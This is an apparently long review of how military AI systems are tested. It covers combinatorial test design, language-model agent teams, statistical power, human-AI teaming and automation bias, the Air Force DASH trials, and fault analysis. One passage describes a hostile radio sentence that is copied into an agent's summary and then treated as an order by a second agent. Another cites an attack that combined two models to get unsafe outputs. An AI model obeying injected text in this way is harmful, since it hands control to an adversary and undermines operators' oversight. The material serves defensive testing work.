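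The savings depend on most failures involving only a few parameters. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) summarises NIST studies from 1999 to 2004, which showed that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. If that pattern holds, 12 well-chosen tests will find most of the failures that 1,024 would. It is less clear that it holds for a trained model, because a classifier might fail only on a particular drone, at a particular angle, against wet trees, at dusk. Testers also have to reduce continuous quantities such as visibility to a few values, and may miss failures that occur between them.

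A failed test also does not show what caused the failure. Each test in the table contains 45 pairs of values. If only test 4 fails, and the same inputs always give the same result, the tester can rule out the 30 pairs that also occur in tests that passed. The cause could then be any of the other 15 pairs or a larger combination of values. A few more tests would usually identify it.

Testers can also count which combinations of values are covered by trials that somebody else planned for other reasons. NIST examined a test set for a system with 82 variables, which engineers had designed by judgment, without a coverage rule. The tests already included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. A defence programme could run the same count on its old range data and use the next flights to test the missing combinations.

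### Teams of autonomous agents

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to machines that work as a team. Its example is a group of satellites of different types that search large areas and inspect particular points. The satellites report to a central controller but act on their own. Each has sensors, moving parts, ordinary control software and AI software that may keep learning after launch.

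One proposal for testing a group of satellites is to work in levels. Testers start with a single satellite and look for combinations of sensor, control software and AI that fail. For example, bought-in control software might crash because its makers never expected the range of values that this sensor produces. When the satellite passes, it becomes a single component at the next level, where the factors include the number and positions of satellites, the state of their links, damage, storms and attacks. Tests at that level check the mission, such as whether the satellites together cover enough ground. If one of these tests fails, testers work back down through the levels to find the part responsible.

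Each extra agent multiplies the number of possible tests, but the number of tests in a covering array grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. Ten satellites with ten two-way settings each have 100 settings and about 10³⁰ combinations. Ten tests are enough to cover every pair of settings, according to the formula in the 2011 survey. They would leave most triples only partly covered, though, and a team of satellites may well fail in ways that involve three of them.

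Lanus and colleagues acknowledge that testers must know the relevant factors in advance and that covering a combination does not guarantee finding the cause of a fault. Their satellite example is an illustration, and they report no trial of the method on a real team. The paper is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but it does not show how many of a team's failures the method would catch.

A covering array is guaranteed to expose a faulty pair only if the pair fails every time it occurs. If an agent fails in one run out of five under the faulty conditions, a single run will probably pass. Testers would need 11 runs of each test to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a set of six tests would require 66 runs.

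### When the interface is text

Nearly every step described so far is harder with software agents based on language models. Such an agent receives a goal, chooses which tools and sources to use, and may hand parts of the job to other agents in ordinary English.

In an August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues examined how far existing military test methods apply to such agents. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, and interviewed a dozen specialists to put the findings in context. They found eight assumptions and think agents weaken all of them.

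| Assumption | What testers take for granted | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each | Agents put together new actions from their tools |
| Specifiable inputs | They know what the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | The list of tools and platforms stays as tested | Agents can gain tools and helper agents later |
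| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step shapes the next, so small variations build up |
| Current evidence | A result holds until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed during the test | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tested parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents send each other text that no tester has seen |
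| Supervision | An operator can understand and stop the system in time | Agents are opaque, fast and able to delegate |

One of their examples shows why sorting behaviour into classes can go wrong. An agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. The first sends a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both fall in the class "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples one proposal might see only the harmless move.

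Their argument about composability starts from the two conditions that let testers build on component results in staged testing. A part must behave after installation much as it did in its own test, and testers must know how the parts affect one another. In an ordinary system, engineers write the interface down before they build it, and testers can work from that document. Between two language-model agents, the interface is whatever the first agent writes at the time and however the second interprets it. The second agent therefore receives inputs that its testers never supplied, which undermines the first condition. The second condition fails because nobody specified the exchange in advance.

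At the airfield, one agent might summarise the tracks and another might draft an engagement plan from the summary. If the first writes "two contacts near the north fence, probably birds", the second might plan as if they were definitely birds. A format check would pass both messages. Text can also contain instructions. If the first agent copies a sentence from a hostile radio message into its summary, the second may treat that sentence as an order.

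Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different positions for the same forces. Staff officers used to talk to one another while writing the plans and might have caught the conflict. Those conversations no longer happen because a central agent now combines the plans.

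The authors say they inferred most of this argument from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and did not test it. They also saw only public documents and chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Agents differ from older systems partly in degree. The airfield's classifier also produces its output at run time, and its errors also reach the tracker unexpectedly, but it must choose among three labels, while an agent can write almost anything. Engineers could narrow that gap by making agents exchange fixed fields instead of prose, though this would make the agents less flexible. The format check would then work again, but an agent could still put the wrong answer in the right field.

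Richard and colleagues suggest treating the way the agents are organised as one more factor in a combinatorial design, although they note that nobody has validated, for systems of this kind, the premise that most failures involve only a few factors. They also suggest fuzzing the messages between agents, which means making many small changes to them to see which ones the next agent ignores and which it magnifies. This is similar to fault injection, in which testers introduce a fault on purpose.

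Testers should also attack the combined system. The study cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose that combination, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary team of agents would fail.

### How much the software around the model matters

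A language-model agent needs a framework, the software that writes its standing instructions, passes its requests to tools and handles errors. Most published scores compare models inside one framework. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model and the framework. It tested three models of similar price in three frameworks, on two kinds of task from each of three benchmarks, and kept the tools and the arrangement of the agents the same.

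Changing the model moved the score by an average of 14.2 percentage points from best to worst, and changing the framework moved it by 12.4 points. In two of the six kinds of task, the framework made a bigger difference than the model. Single results could differ far more. On one benchmark's travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 in one framework and 59.5 in another.

The researchers also traced one failure to the interaction between GPT-5-mini and a framework that required the agent to use a tool at every step. GPT-5-mini responded by asking the user one question after another until it reached the limit of five. It then misread the error message and repeated the same request up to 23 times. It often finished the task, but used at least ten times as much text as the other models. The other models coped with that framework, and GPT-5-mini did not behave this way in the other frameworks,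 so testing the framework only with other models, or GPT-5-mini only in other frameworks, would have missed the failure.

Random variation could account for part of these averages, because the range of three scores is never negative and chance differences therefore don't cancel out. If repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of three points, the best and worst of three identical set-ups would differ by about five points on average. That wouldn't explain a gap of 31 points. Emde and colleagues warn that such evaluations are noisy, and they put more weight on the overall pattern than on single comparisons.

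A comparison of two designs can also mislead if one gives its agents more information, because its better score may not be due to how the agents coordinate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises most earlier comparisons for this flaw. It kept the model, tools, prompt template and output limit the same and changed only the coordination. An airfield team comparing two ways of linking the tracker and recommender should likewise give both versions the same radar and camera data.

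### How much of a difference is noise?

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, compared ways for agents to share warnings about failed attempts. They used 100 customer-service tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a second copy of the model playing the customer. Two of the methods should have performed equally well on the first attempt at each task, because there were no warnings to share yet. One of them scored ten points higher in the first round, but the gap was zero in the second. The average gap over both rounds was five points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12.

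A comparison with a third version was more misleading. The first round showed a gap of 18 points, which passed a standard significance test even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The second round showed a gap of three points in the opposite direction. Stopping after one round could have led to publishing a large effect that did not exist. Part of the variation probably came from the simulated customer, whose opening words differed between runs and changed how the conversations developed.

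Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared their interval with ten published gains from coordination designs, taken from eight papers. Seven of the gains were smaller than 12 points, the upper end of the interval. The comparison shows that readers cannot judge such a gain unless the researchers also report how much the same system varies when nothing has changed. Richard and colleagues read too much into it when they cite it as evidence that the effects are smaller than the systems' own variability. The ten results come from other models and other tasks, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison illustrative. In a smaller check on airline tasks, their own gaps fell to about zero. The upper end of an interval also depends on the number of runs, so a gain of six points measured over several thousand tasks could be real.

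They recommend counting only the runs in which coordination could have affected the result. At the airfield, a new way of handing tracks between two units can help only when a drone crosses from one to the other, so including other raids adds noise. Excluding those runs leaves less data. When they restricted their own results in this way, each comparison had between 8 and 17 informative pairs, too few to tell whether the warnings helped.

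The number of runs a tester needs follows from a standard formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of two versions. At 5% significance and 80% power, the approximate number of runs per version is:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

At this significance level, testers would wrongly report a difference between two equally good versions one time in 20. At this power, they would detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five. Telling an 80% success rate from 75% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 runs per version. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 runs per version, and telling 80% from 60% takes about 80, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

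Testing two versions at 1,090 runs each takes 2,180 runs, which is more than seven months of daily flying at ten live raids a day. A simulator that runs 100 ten-minute raids at once would finish in under four hours. With only 40 live runs per version, a team could reliably detect a fall from 80% to about 50%, but not a much smaller one. Teams therefore need simulation to detect small differences between versions, and live trials to check whether the simulation can be trusted.

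Testers can reduce the number of runs somewhat by giving both versions the same raids and comparing them raid by raid. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that, for a five-point gain over a 50% success rate, this pairing cuts the runs needed per version from 1,565 to 1,003. The raids still have to vary, because a thousand runs of one recorded raid measure performance on that raid precisely but reveal little about performance on other raids. If the agents keep a memory, testers also need to reset it before every run so that later runs don't test a system that has already seen the earlier raids.

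## How is a team of people and AI tested?

Two of the airfield's five interfaces involve a person. Testers can replay a recorded raid to the tracker a thousand times, but an operator gets tired, remembers the raid and forms an opinion of the recommender. Testing a team is therefore more like a psychology experiment than a software test. The basic design compares how people alone, the AI alone and the team perform on the same missions.

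### Comparing people, AI and the team

In the people-alone runs at the airfield, operators work from the radar and camera displays, as they did before they had the recommender. In the AI-alone runs, which should take place in a simulator, the recommender's top choice counts as the decision. Suppose the operators alone stop 80% of the drones, the recommender alone stops 90%, and the team stops 85%. Evaluators who skipped the AI-alone runs would report a gain of five percentage points and would not learn that the operators' changes to the recommender's choices did more harm than good.

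Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites the meta-analysis as a reason to think that officers' trust in such teams may be misplaced. The experiments used AI from before 2024, but if the pattern still holds, adding a person will lower the average score on more tasks as AI improves. An armed service may still want the person there for legal reasons, or to prevent rare disasters that barely affect an average, but it should know how much the person lowers average performance.

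An operator who flies the same raid three times will learn it, so testers usually split the operators into groups and rotate the raids. Each raid then appears in every condition, and no condition always comes last, when operators have had the most practice.

Testers also have to decide which arrangement of people and AI counts as the team. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone films the road ahead, a human or an AI judges whether the road is clear, and one of them picks the route. The AI is faster, but its performance varies more with the terrain. In one arrangement, the human must approve the AI's judgments. In another, the AI can overrule the human when it is more confident. In a third, the human may veto a route but need not act. Changing only the arrangement, with technical performance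 held constant, changed the results significantly. The teams' results did not reliably fall between the human-only and AI-only results. Enlarging the map without changing the density of mines also greatly changed how well some arrangements did relative to others.

However, this experiment used programmed rules in place of people. Under one rule, the confidence the simulated human requires from the AI falls after each correct judgment and rises by 20% after the vehicle hits a mine. That is a reasonable guess about trust, but Helmer and colleagues think there is currently no validated way to model people in such tests. The simulation is good evidence that the arrangement can matter, and a test team could use a similar simulation to choose two or three arrangements to try with real operators.

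### What testers measure

| Measure | How testers get it at the airfield | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mission result | Count drones stopped, friendly aircraft engaged and interceptors wasted | A bad decision can end well by luck |
| Time | Log the seconds from first detection to the order | Operators are fastest when they approve without reading |
| Workload | Ask operators to rate it, or give them a small side task and see how it suffers | Low workload may mean that an operator has stopped checking |
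| Situation awareness | Freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask where the threats are | The questions remind operators to pay attention |
| Calibrated reliance | Compare each acceptance or rejection with the truth | The trial may contain few cases in which the AI was wrong |

Calibrated reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sort decisions into four outcomes: correct use (following correct advice), correct rejection (rejecting incorrect advice), automation bias (following incorrect advice) and algorithm aversion (rejecting correct advice).

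Aversion to a machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In the session his group ran in Seoul, Helmer noted that testers often overlook this possibility. They also rarely check the assumption that a person will step in to correct the machine's errors.

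### Automation bias and the operator out of the loop

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on bad advice, for example by engaging a bird that the recommender has ranked first. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, the operator may miss a drone that the recommender leaves off its list, even though the radar display shows it. To test for omissions, evaluators have to remove real threats from the list and see whether the operator notices.

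War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem in targeting, where an AI-enabled workflow can narrow the options before the commander knows that there was a choice. In the classic case of automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. A log of what the operator accepted and rejected would not reveal the missing options, so evaluators need a separate record of everything the system could have shown.

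People who monitor a machine instead of doing the task themselves also lose track of the situation, which psychologists call being out of the loop. Summarising the research, Richard and colleagues report that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but makes recovery worse when the automation fails. People who are monitoring notice failures later, and then need time to understand the situation before they can respond usefully. The time available is one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over, and often matters more than their experience.

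At the airfield, testers could measure this by freezing the recommender's list an hour into a quiet shift. They would time how long the operator takes to notice, and then to make the first sound decision. For comparison, they would test crews who had spent the same hour working by hand.

### Counting the errors that get through

An AI error affects the mission when a person accepts it, so the rate of uncaught errors is:

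P(AI wrong) × P(person accepts, given that the AI is wrong)

If the recommender is wrong in 4% of its proposals and operators accept a quarter of those, 1% of all proposals are uncaught errors.

Average team accuracy can hide large differences in this rate. Suppose one crew approves everything, so it is right 96% of the time, like the recommender. A second crew rejects half of the wrong proposals, but also 2% of the right ones by mistake, so it is right 96.1% of the time. Yet the first crew lets through twice as many AI errors. If an enemy's decoys then triple the recommender's error rate to 12%, the first crew's accuracy falls to 88%, while the second's falls only to 92%.

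A more accurate AI can make a team less reliable. Helmer and colleagues warn that an AI with 95% reliability, whose mistakes people struggle to fix, may in practice be less reliable than one with 90% that works better with its operators. For instance, if operators accept 60% of the more accurate AI's errors because they are hard to spot, and 20% of the other's, uncaught errors make up 3% of the first AI's outputs and 2% of the second's.

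Testers can easily measure the AI's error rate by running it alone thousands of times. To measure how often operators accept wrong proposals, they need people, and they can count only the cases in which the AI errs. Suppose a commander wants 95% confidence that operators accept fewer than 5% of wrong proposals. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that operators reject n wrong proposals in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. So the operators have to reject 59 wrong proposals out of 59. If they accept one, the trial needs 93 wrong proposals in total, with no others accepted.

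A recommender that errs 4% of the time makes 59 errors, on average, in 1,475 ordinary proposals (59 ÷ 0.04), but nearly half of all test sets that size would contain fewer than 59. An operator who handles 20 proposals a minute would need about 74 minutes to get through 1,475, and a staff that spends 20 minutes on each plan would need almost 500 hours.

Even a good crew can easily fail this test. One that accepts only 1% of wrong proposals has a 45% chance of accepting at least one in 59. Operators who exceed the limit can also pass, because the arithmetic assumes that the 59 cases are independent. If one operator in ten approves everything and the other nine catch every error, the true acceptance rate is 10%, twice the limit. But if a single operator sees all 59 errors, the trial has a 90% chance of recording no wrong approvals. With 20 operators who see about three errors each, that chance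 falls to 12%.

### Planting errors without putting operators on guard

Waiting for natural errors is slow, so testers plant them by replacing some of the recommender's proposals with wrong ones. If they plant too many, such as one wrong proposal in four, operators will soon check everything. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A crew that does well in a trial full of errors may therefore do much worse in service, after the recommender has made no errors for a week.

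The cleanest remedy is to plant errors at their natural rate. Fifty-nine operators could each see 25 proposals, one of them wrong. Planting doesn't reduce the total, which is again 1,475 proposals, but it guarantees the number of errors and lets the testers choose what kind they are. Finding that many operators is harder, because most programmes can get tens of participants at best, according to Helmer and colleagues. With 20 operators, each would need to see about 75 proposals, three of them wrong. Testers should then analyse each operator's first error separately, because anyone who catches it is likely to be more careful afterwards.

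If testing at the AI's natural error rate isn't practical, testers can give different groups different error rates, such as 5%, 10% and 25%, and compare how often people accept the AI's errors. A steep rise in acceptance as errors become rarer would be a sign that the testers' estimate for real service is too optimistic.

Another option is to spread the planted errors over months of routine training. Airport security does something similar when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags and records whether the screener spots them. At the airfield, planted errors would have to stay in simulated raids, away from a live interceptor, and operators would need to be told about each one afterwards.

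The briefing can also change how much operators rely on the AI. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment with cadets, described below, participants changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested as when they heard that testing was still under way. If trial operators hear that the recommender is a prototype, while operators in service hear that it passed its tests, the trial will probably underestimate reliance.

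Testers also need to know which errors to plant. The recommender's own past mistakes are a good start, since invented ones may be too obvious. For mistakes that nobody has seen yet, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method that engineers can use before the system exists. It has five steps:

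1. Draw the activities of the human and the machine in parallel lanes, each as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point at which one passes something to the other.
3. Check each of those points against a general list of failures.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the actual task.
5. Trace its causes and effects through the diagram.

The general list includes questions about the machine: how often its output is acceptable, whether its mistakes follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in input greatly alters the output, how it reports uncertainty, and how well it works near the limits of its design conditions. Another question on the list is whether people will use the output as the designer intended.

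One example is an imaginary AI that suggests landing sequences to an air traffic controller when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. The AI might make a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. After this has happened a few times, the controller might ignore the AI altogether or follow it without understanding it. The same fault can therefore lead to too little reliance or too much, so testers have to look for both. At the airfield, testers could feed in two drones that are almost equally dangerous, so that the drones keep swapping places at the top of the threat list, and watch what operators do.

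Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method on this one invented system and do not measure how many real failures the method would find. The method produces a list of things to test, but does not show how operators will behave.

### What soldiers do with AI advice

The cadets in that experiment were 236 students at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025. Each saw ten aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In eight-ninths of the conditions, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The advice was right in half of these conditions and wrong in the other half. The remaining ninth had no advice. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from an earlier study in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the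 same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022.

On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. A tester needs the rates for trials in which the AI was wrong, which were an estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. At 8.3%, the cadets would have less than a 1% chance of rejecting 59 wrong answers in a row.

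Even 8.3% may underestimate the rate for an AI in service. The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, which could have made participants wary. The figure also counts only people who changed their minds, so it excludes cadets who made the same mistake as the AI from the start.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. There is reason to doubt this, because the analysis seems to include nearly all of the easy trials with AI advice, although it is described in the paper as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 such trials in total, and the analysis has 516. Many of the cadets counted as averse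 probably had the right answer already and had nothing to change.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and experience with AI, but say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% when practising, compared with 52% for the other group. The larger nine-country study suggests that knowledge of AI matters, though not in a simple way. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little tended to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

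Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found a different pattern in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting aid, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky (2026) stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that this is one study with clear limits.

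This preference for human sources is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests, but it does not show how many errors they catch. An officer who is warier of the AI than of a colleague can still approve most of the bad targets that each suggests.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that labels of the kind an AI would add to video made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. Each of the 81 trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and had to decide whether to fire a simulated gun. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels and others had none. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. A longer report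 on the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

That limit may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The Australian trainees could see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, so they had little use for a label. The airfield's operator sees a ranked list, and the Patriot crews had a few seconds and no good second source. A test team can't assume that operators who are unable to check a system's answers will accept them at the same rate as people in an experiment who could.

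The Israeli researchers found that explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Richard and colleagues cite other research in which explanations increased over-reliance, particularly when they were hard to follow or merely made the output sound plausible. Testers need to present both right and wrong proposals, with and without the explanation, because an explanation that raises acceptance of both has only made the operator more trusting.

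Participants in experiments also have less at stake than commanders do. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who follows personal judgment and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can say it was the most advanced tool available. If that incentive is strong, experiments with no career consequences will underestimate how much commanders rely on AI.

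### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are some of the best-known public trials of AI with military staff. In each sprint, teams of software developers spend about two weeks with Air Force crews in Las Vegas and build tools for one part of planning a battle. Three sprints took place in 2025.

In the first, the tools doubled the number of problems crews could address and tripled the number of valid solutions, Breaking Defense reported. An Air Force colonel said machine errors were "on par with human error".

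In DASH-2, AI tools had to match weapons and aircraft to targets. They produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools were therefore roughly 400 times as fast per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

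The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive. It reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The accounts are compatible if the human staff also made many mistakes. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check all 6,000.

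In DASH-3, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with AI tools from six companies and one in-house team. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

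Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and they often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and writing such plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out. Henley reports that the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. That matters because Claude's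 example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved weather.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Even if the tools' scores differed only by luck, the best would be above their average.

Still, an officer who approved every plan from the best tool without reading it would have put forward an invalid plan 3% of the time, while 52% of the human planners' plans were invalid. In that scenario and with that preparation, relying too little on the AI would have been a bigger problem than relying on it too much.

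DASH has produced much better public evidence about the AI's plans than about the team. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2, but the published figures mostly describe the software's output and do not show how often operators caught a bad plan. Henley reports that operators' trust rose during DASH-3, and quotes a lieutenant who called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions". Higher trust is an improvement only if it matches the tool's quality, so operators should trust a tool that scores 97% more than one that scores 70%.

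In May 2026 the Air Force joined three AI tools from different teams into a single workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). One tool identified objects, one matched weapons to them and one wrote plans. A captain said that five or six tasks could now be done in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund said the data was still being analysed. If each tool were right 97% of the time and they failed independently, all three would be right about 91% of the time, and an operator who saw only the final plan would have trouble telling where an error began. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes another recent sprint, which compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools and showed crews and developers measurements of the process after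 each trial, but it gives no error rates.

### When does an operator amount to oversight?

Richard and colleagues write that an operator overseeing an AI system needs a usable idea of what the system is doing and is likely to do next, the authority to intervene, enough time, and a manageable number of things to watch. They do not accept an operator's presence as proof of oversight, though militaries often answer worries about AI errors by saying that a person makes the final decision.

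One of their illustrations is a system that constantly reassigns tasks as military units' circumstances change. How much each officer has to review depends on the system's pace rather than the size of the staff, so officers have the least time when the fighting is most intense. The approval rate is little help in judging whether they are coping, because a rate of 99% could come from a careful officer with an excellent system or from one who approves a mediocre system's decisions out of habit. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it, and Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. Such records can give evaluators reason to suspect that officers are approving decisions without checking them properly, but evaluators still need cases in which they know the AI was wrong.

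Richard and colleagues do not assess how testers could show that supervision works. Showing this would require experiments with people, which their review did not cover, and a stable system to measure against. Operators cannot learn how far to trust an agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

The Israeli and Australian results suggest that soldiers do not defer to AI automatically, so an operator may well catch errors. How many they catch depends heavily on the workload. To measure this at the airfield, testers could raise the number of proposals per minute in steps, keep the share of planted errors the same, and find the rate at which operators start to miss them. The operating rules could then set a limit below that rate and include a plan for raids that exceed it.

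## How do testers trace the effects of one subsystem's failure?

An operator can reject a bad proposal only if the console shows some sign of the mistake. Whether it does depends on how the tracker and the recommender handled the original error. Testers can work out the error's likely path on paper, then cause the failure deliberately to check their prediction.

### Three analyses of one failure

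Suppose a drone approaches the airfield and the classifier labels it "bird" with a confidence score of 0.95. Safety engineers commonly use three methods to analyse a failure like this.

Failure modes and effects analysis starts with a part and works upwards. Engineers list the ways the part can fail. For each one they write down the effect on the next part, the effect on the mission and how anyone would notice. The entry for this failure might look like this:

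| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and failure | Classifier labels a drone "bird" with a score of 0.95 |
| Effect on the tracker | Stores "bird" for that track |
| Effect on the recommender | Ranks the track near the bottom |
| Effect on the operator | Sees no proposal to engage |
| Effect on the mission | The drone reaches the airfield |
| How anyone would notice | No automatic check; the operator might notice an odd speed on the radar display |

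The last row is the most useful because it shows that one wrong label can defeat the whole defence without setting off an alarm. Checking every part this way also finds failures that nobody was worried about. But engineers usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss the effects of several failures together.

Suppose they respond by adding a speed check, which makes the tracker ignore a "bird" label on anything too fast to be a bird. A fault tree can show how much this helps. It starts with an unwanted event, such as a drone reaching the airfield without being engaged, and works down through the possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the event above them, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The wrong label and a failure of the speed check now sit under an AND gate. If the classifier mislabels 5% of drones and the speed check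 misses 10% of those, 0.5% of drones get through this way.

While drawing the tree, engineers may also find that the tracker uses the same clock to match labels to tracks and to calculate speed. If the clock is out of step for 1% of drones, and this defeats both safeguards, about 1.5% get through, three times as many as without the clock fault. The earlier method would have had separate entries for the clock and the classifier, with nothing to connect them. However, a fault tree covers only the event at the top. This one leaves out the case where the classifier labels a helicopter "drone", which needs its own tree.

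System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers diagram who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. They then ask whether each command could be dangerous if it is given, not given, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. At the airfield, the danger is that the operator doesn't give the order to engage, because the console shows a bird without the camera picture or the score. This points to giving the operator better feedback, a repair that the other two methods might not suggest.

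STPA can also find accidents in which no part is broken. Suppose the classifier corrects its label after eight seconds, when the drone is closer, but the tracker keeps the first label for 15 seconds so that the symbols on the screen don't flicker. Every part meets its specification, but the order still comes too late. A list of failed parts would omit this, and a fault tree includes it only if somebody has already thought of it. The drone-boat accident of June 2025 was partly of this kind, because the 80-metre rule worked as designed.

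STPA gives no probabilities, and the analysis will probably miss any interaction left out of the diagram. STPA seems especially useful when different organisations build the parts. Thomas (2024) described its use on an uncrewed aircraft flown by AI agents, where separate programmes had done their development work before the aircraft and the agents were combined.

The closest published analysis to the airfield is a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, drew failure trees for AI aids in air and missile defence. In their ship-defence scenario, bad training data leads either to a hostile attack getting through or to an attack on something that was not hostile. They also considered an AI aid that chooses the wrong action because another AI aid disagrees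 with it. The team based the scenarios partly on professional experience, so the trees show what could plausibly go wrong but not how often it does.

### Fault injection, step by step

To inject a fault, testers begin by choosing which one to cause. On the link from the classifier to the tracker, the main candidates would be:

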